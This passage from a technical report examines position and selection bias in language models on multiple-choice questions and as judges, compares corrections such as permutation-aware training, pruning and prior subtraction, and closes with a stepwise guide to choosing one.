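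*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* overstates what its training adds in its main results, because it compares the trained model's step-by-step answers with the original model's direct ones. When both models reason before answering, Llama-3.1-8B's consistency rises from 68.2% to 88.0% on MT-Bench and from 84.2% to 92.9% on ARC-Challenge, and its accuracy rises by 8.9 and 4.7 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same kind of data produces much of this gain without comparing different orders of the options, reaching a consistency of 80.6% on MT-Bench and 92.1% on ARC-Challenge.

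The trained model still had a clear position bias on hard comparisons. On JudgeBench, it preferred the same response in 79.0% of pairs after the labels were changed, but in only 45.5% after the responses switched places.

Choi and colleagues propose two methods. One, bias node pruning, looks for a direction in the model's last layer that is associated with biased answers, and removes the output weights that interact with it most. In tests by Guda and colleagues, pruning changed accuracy by less than one point for Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-2 on all four datasets, and raised it for Llama-3.2-3B. Pruning permanently alters the weights, so a user should also check the model on other kinds of tasks.

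The second method adds an answer such as "I don't know" to the list. It works with any model, since it changes only the prompt. The wording matters, at least when choosing the extra option is the signal to stop. In Choice Funnel, the exact-match score was 1.1 to 2.2 points higher with "None of the above" than with "I don't know", which the models tended not to choose.

### Choosing a correction

The choice depends on the kind of harm, the access to the model and the budget for each question.

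1. Measure the uncorrected model with the earlier test protocol, and let it reason first if it will do so in use. A model with a low flip rate and a narrow placement range may need no correction.

2. Decide which error matters. When comparing models on a test with an uneven answer key, look mainly at the placement range. If somebody will act on each answer, look at the flip rate. Where a wrong answer is costly, it can be better to keep the disagreement between orders visible and send those questions to a person than to let a vote hide it.

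3. If letter probabilities are available, the model answers directly and the budget is about one run per question, subtract a global prior. Use PriDe when the options can be reordered. For fixed labels such as "positive" and "negative", use a batch estimate if the labels are about equally common. If they aren't, estimate the prior from a small balanced sample and multiply the known label frequencies back in.

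4. If the budget allows two or more runs, combine orders. With probabilities, subtract the prior first and then apply the reversal product. With text only, take one answer or more from each rotation and choose the most frequent content. Cache the question if it is long.

5. For a judge, ask in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie. To rank many models from a large set of verdicts, record which response came first and fit a position preference for each judge.

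6. If the bias differs between languages, topics or lengths of the option list, estimate a separate prior for each group. For preferences that vary within a group, use several orders, or attention-guided correction if the model's internals are accessible.

7. Consider training only if the user controls the weights and will ask enough questions to repay the cost. Reinforcement learning needs correct answers, while rank-1 fine-tuning doesn't. Test either one on questions from outside the training set.

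The last step for any correction is to repeat the test protocol with it and keep the uncorrected model if the error chosen in step 2 hasn't decreased.
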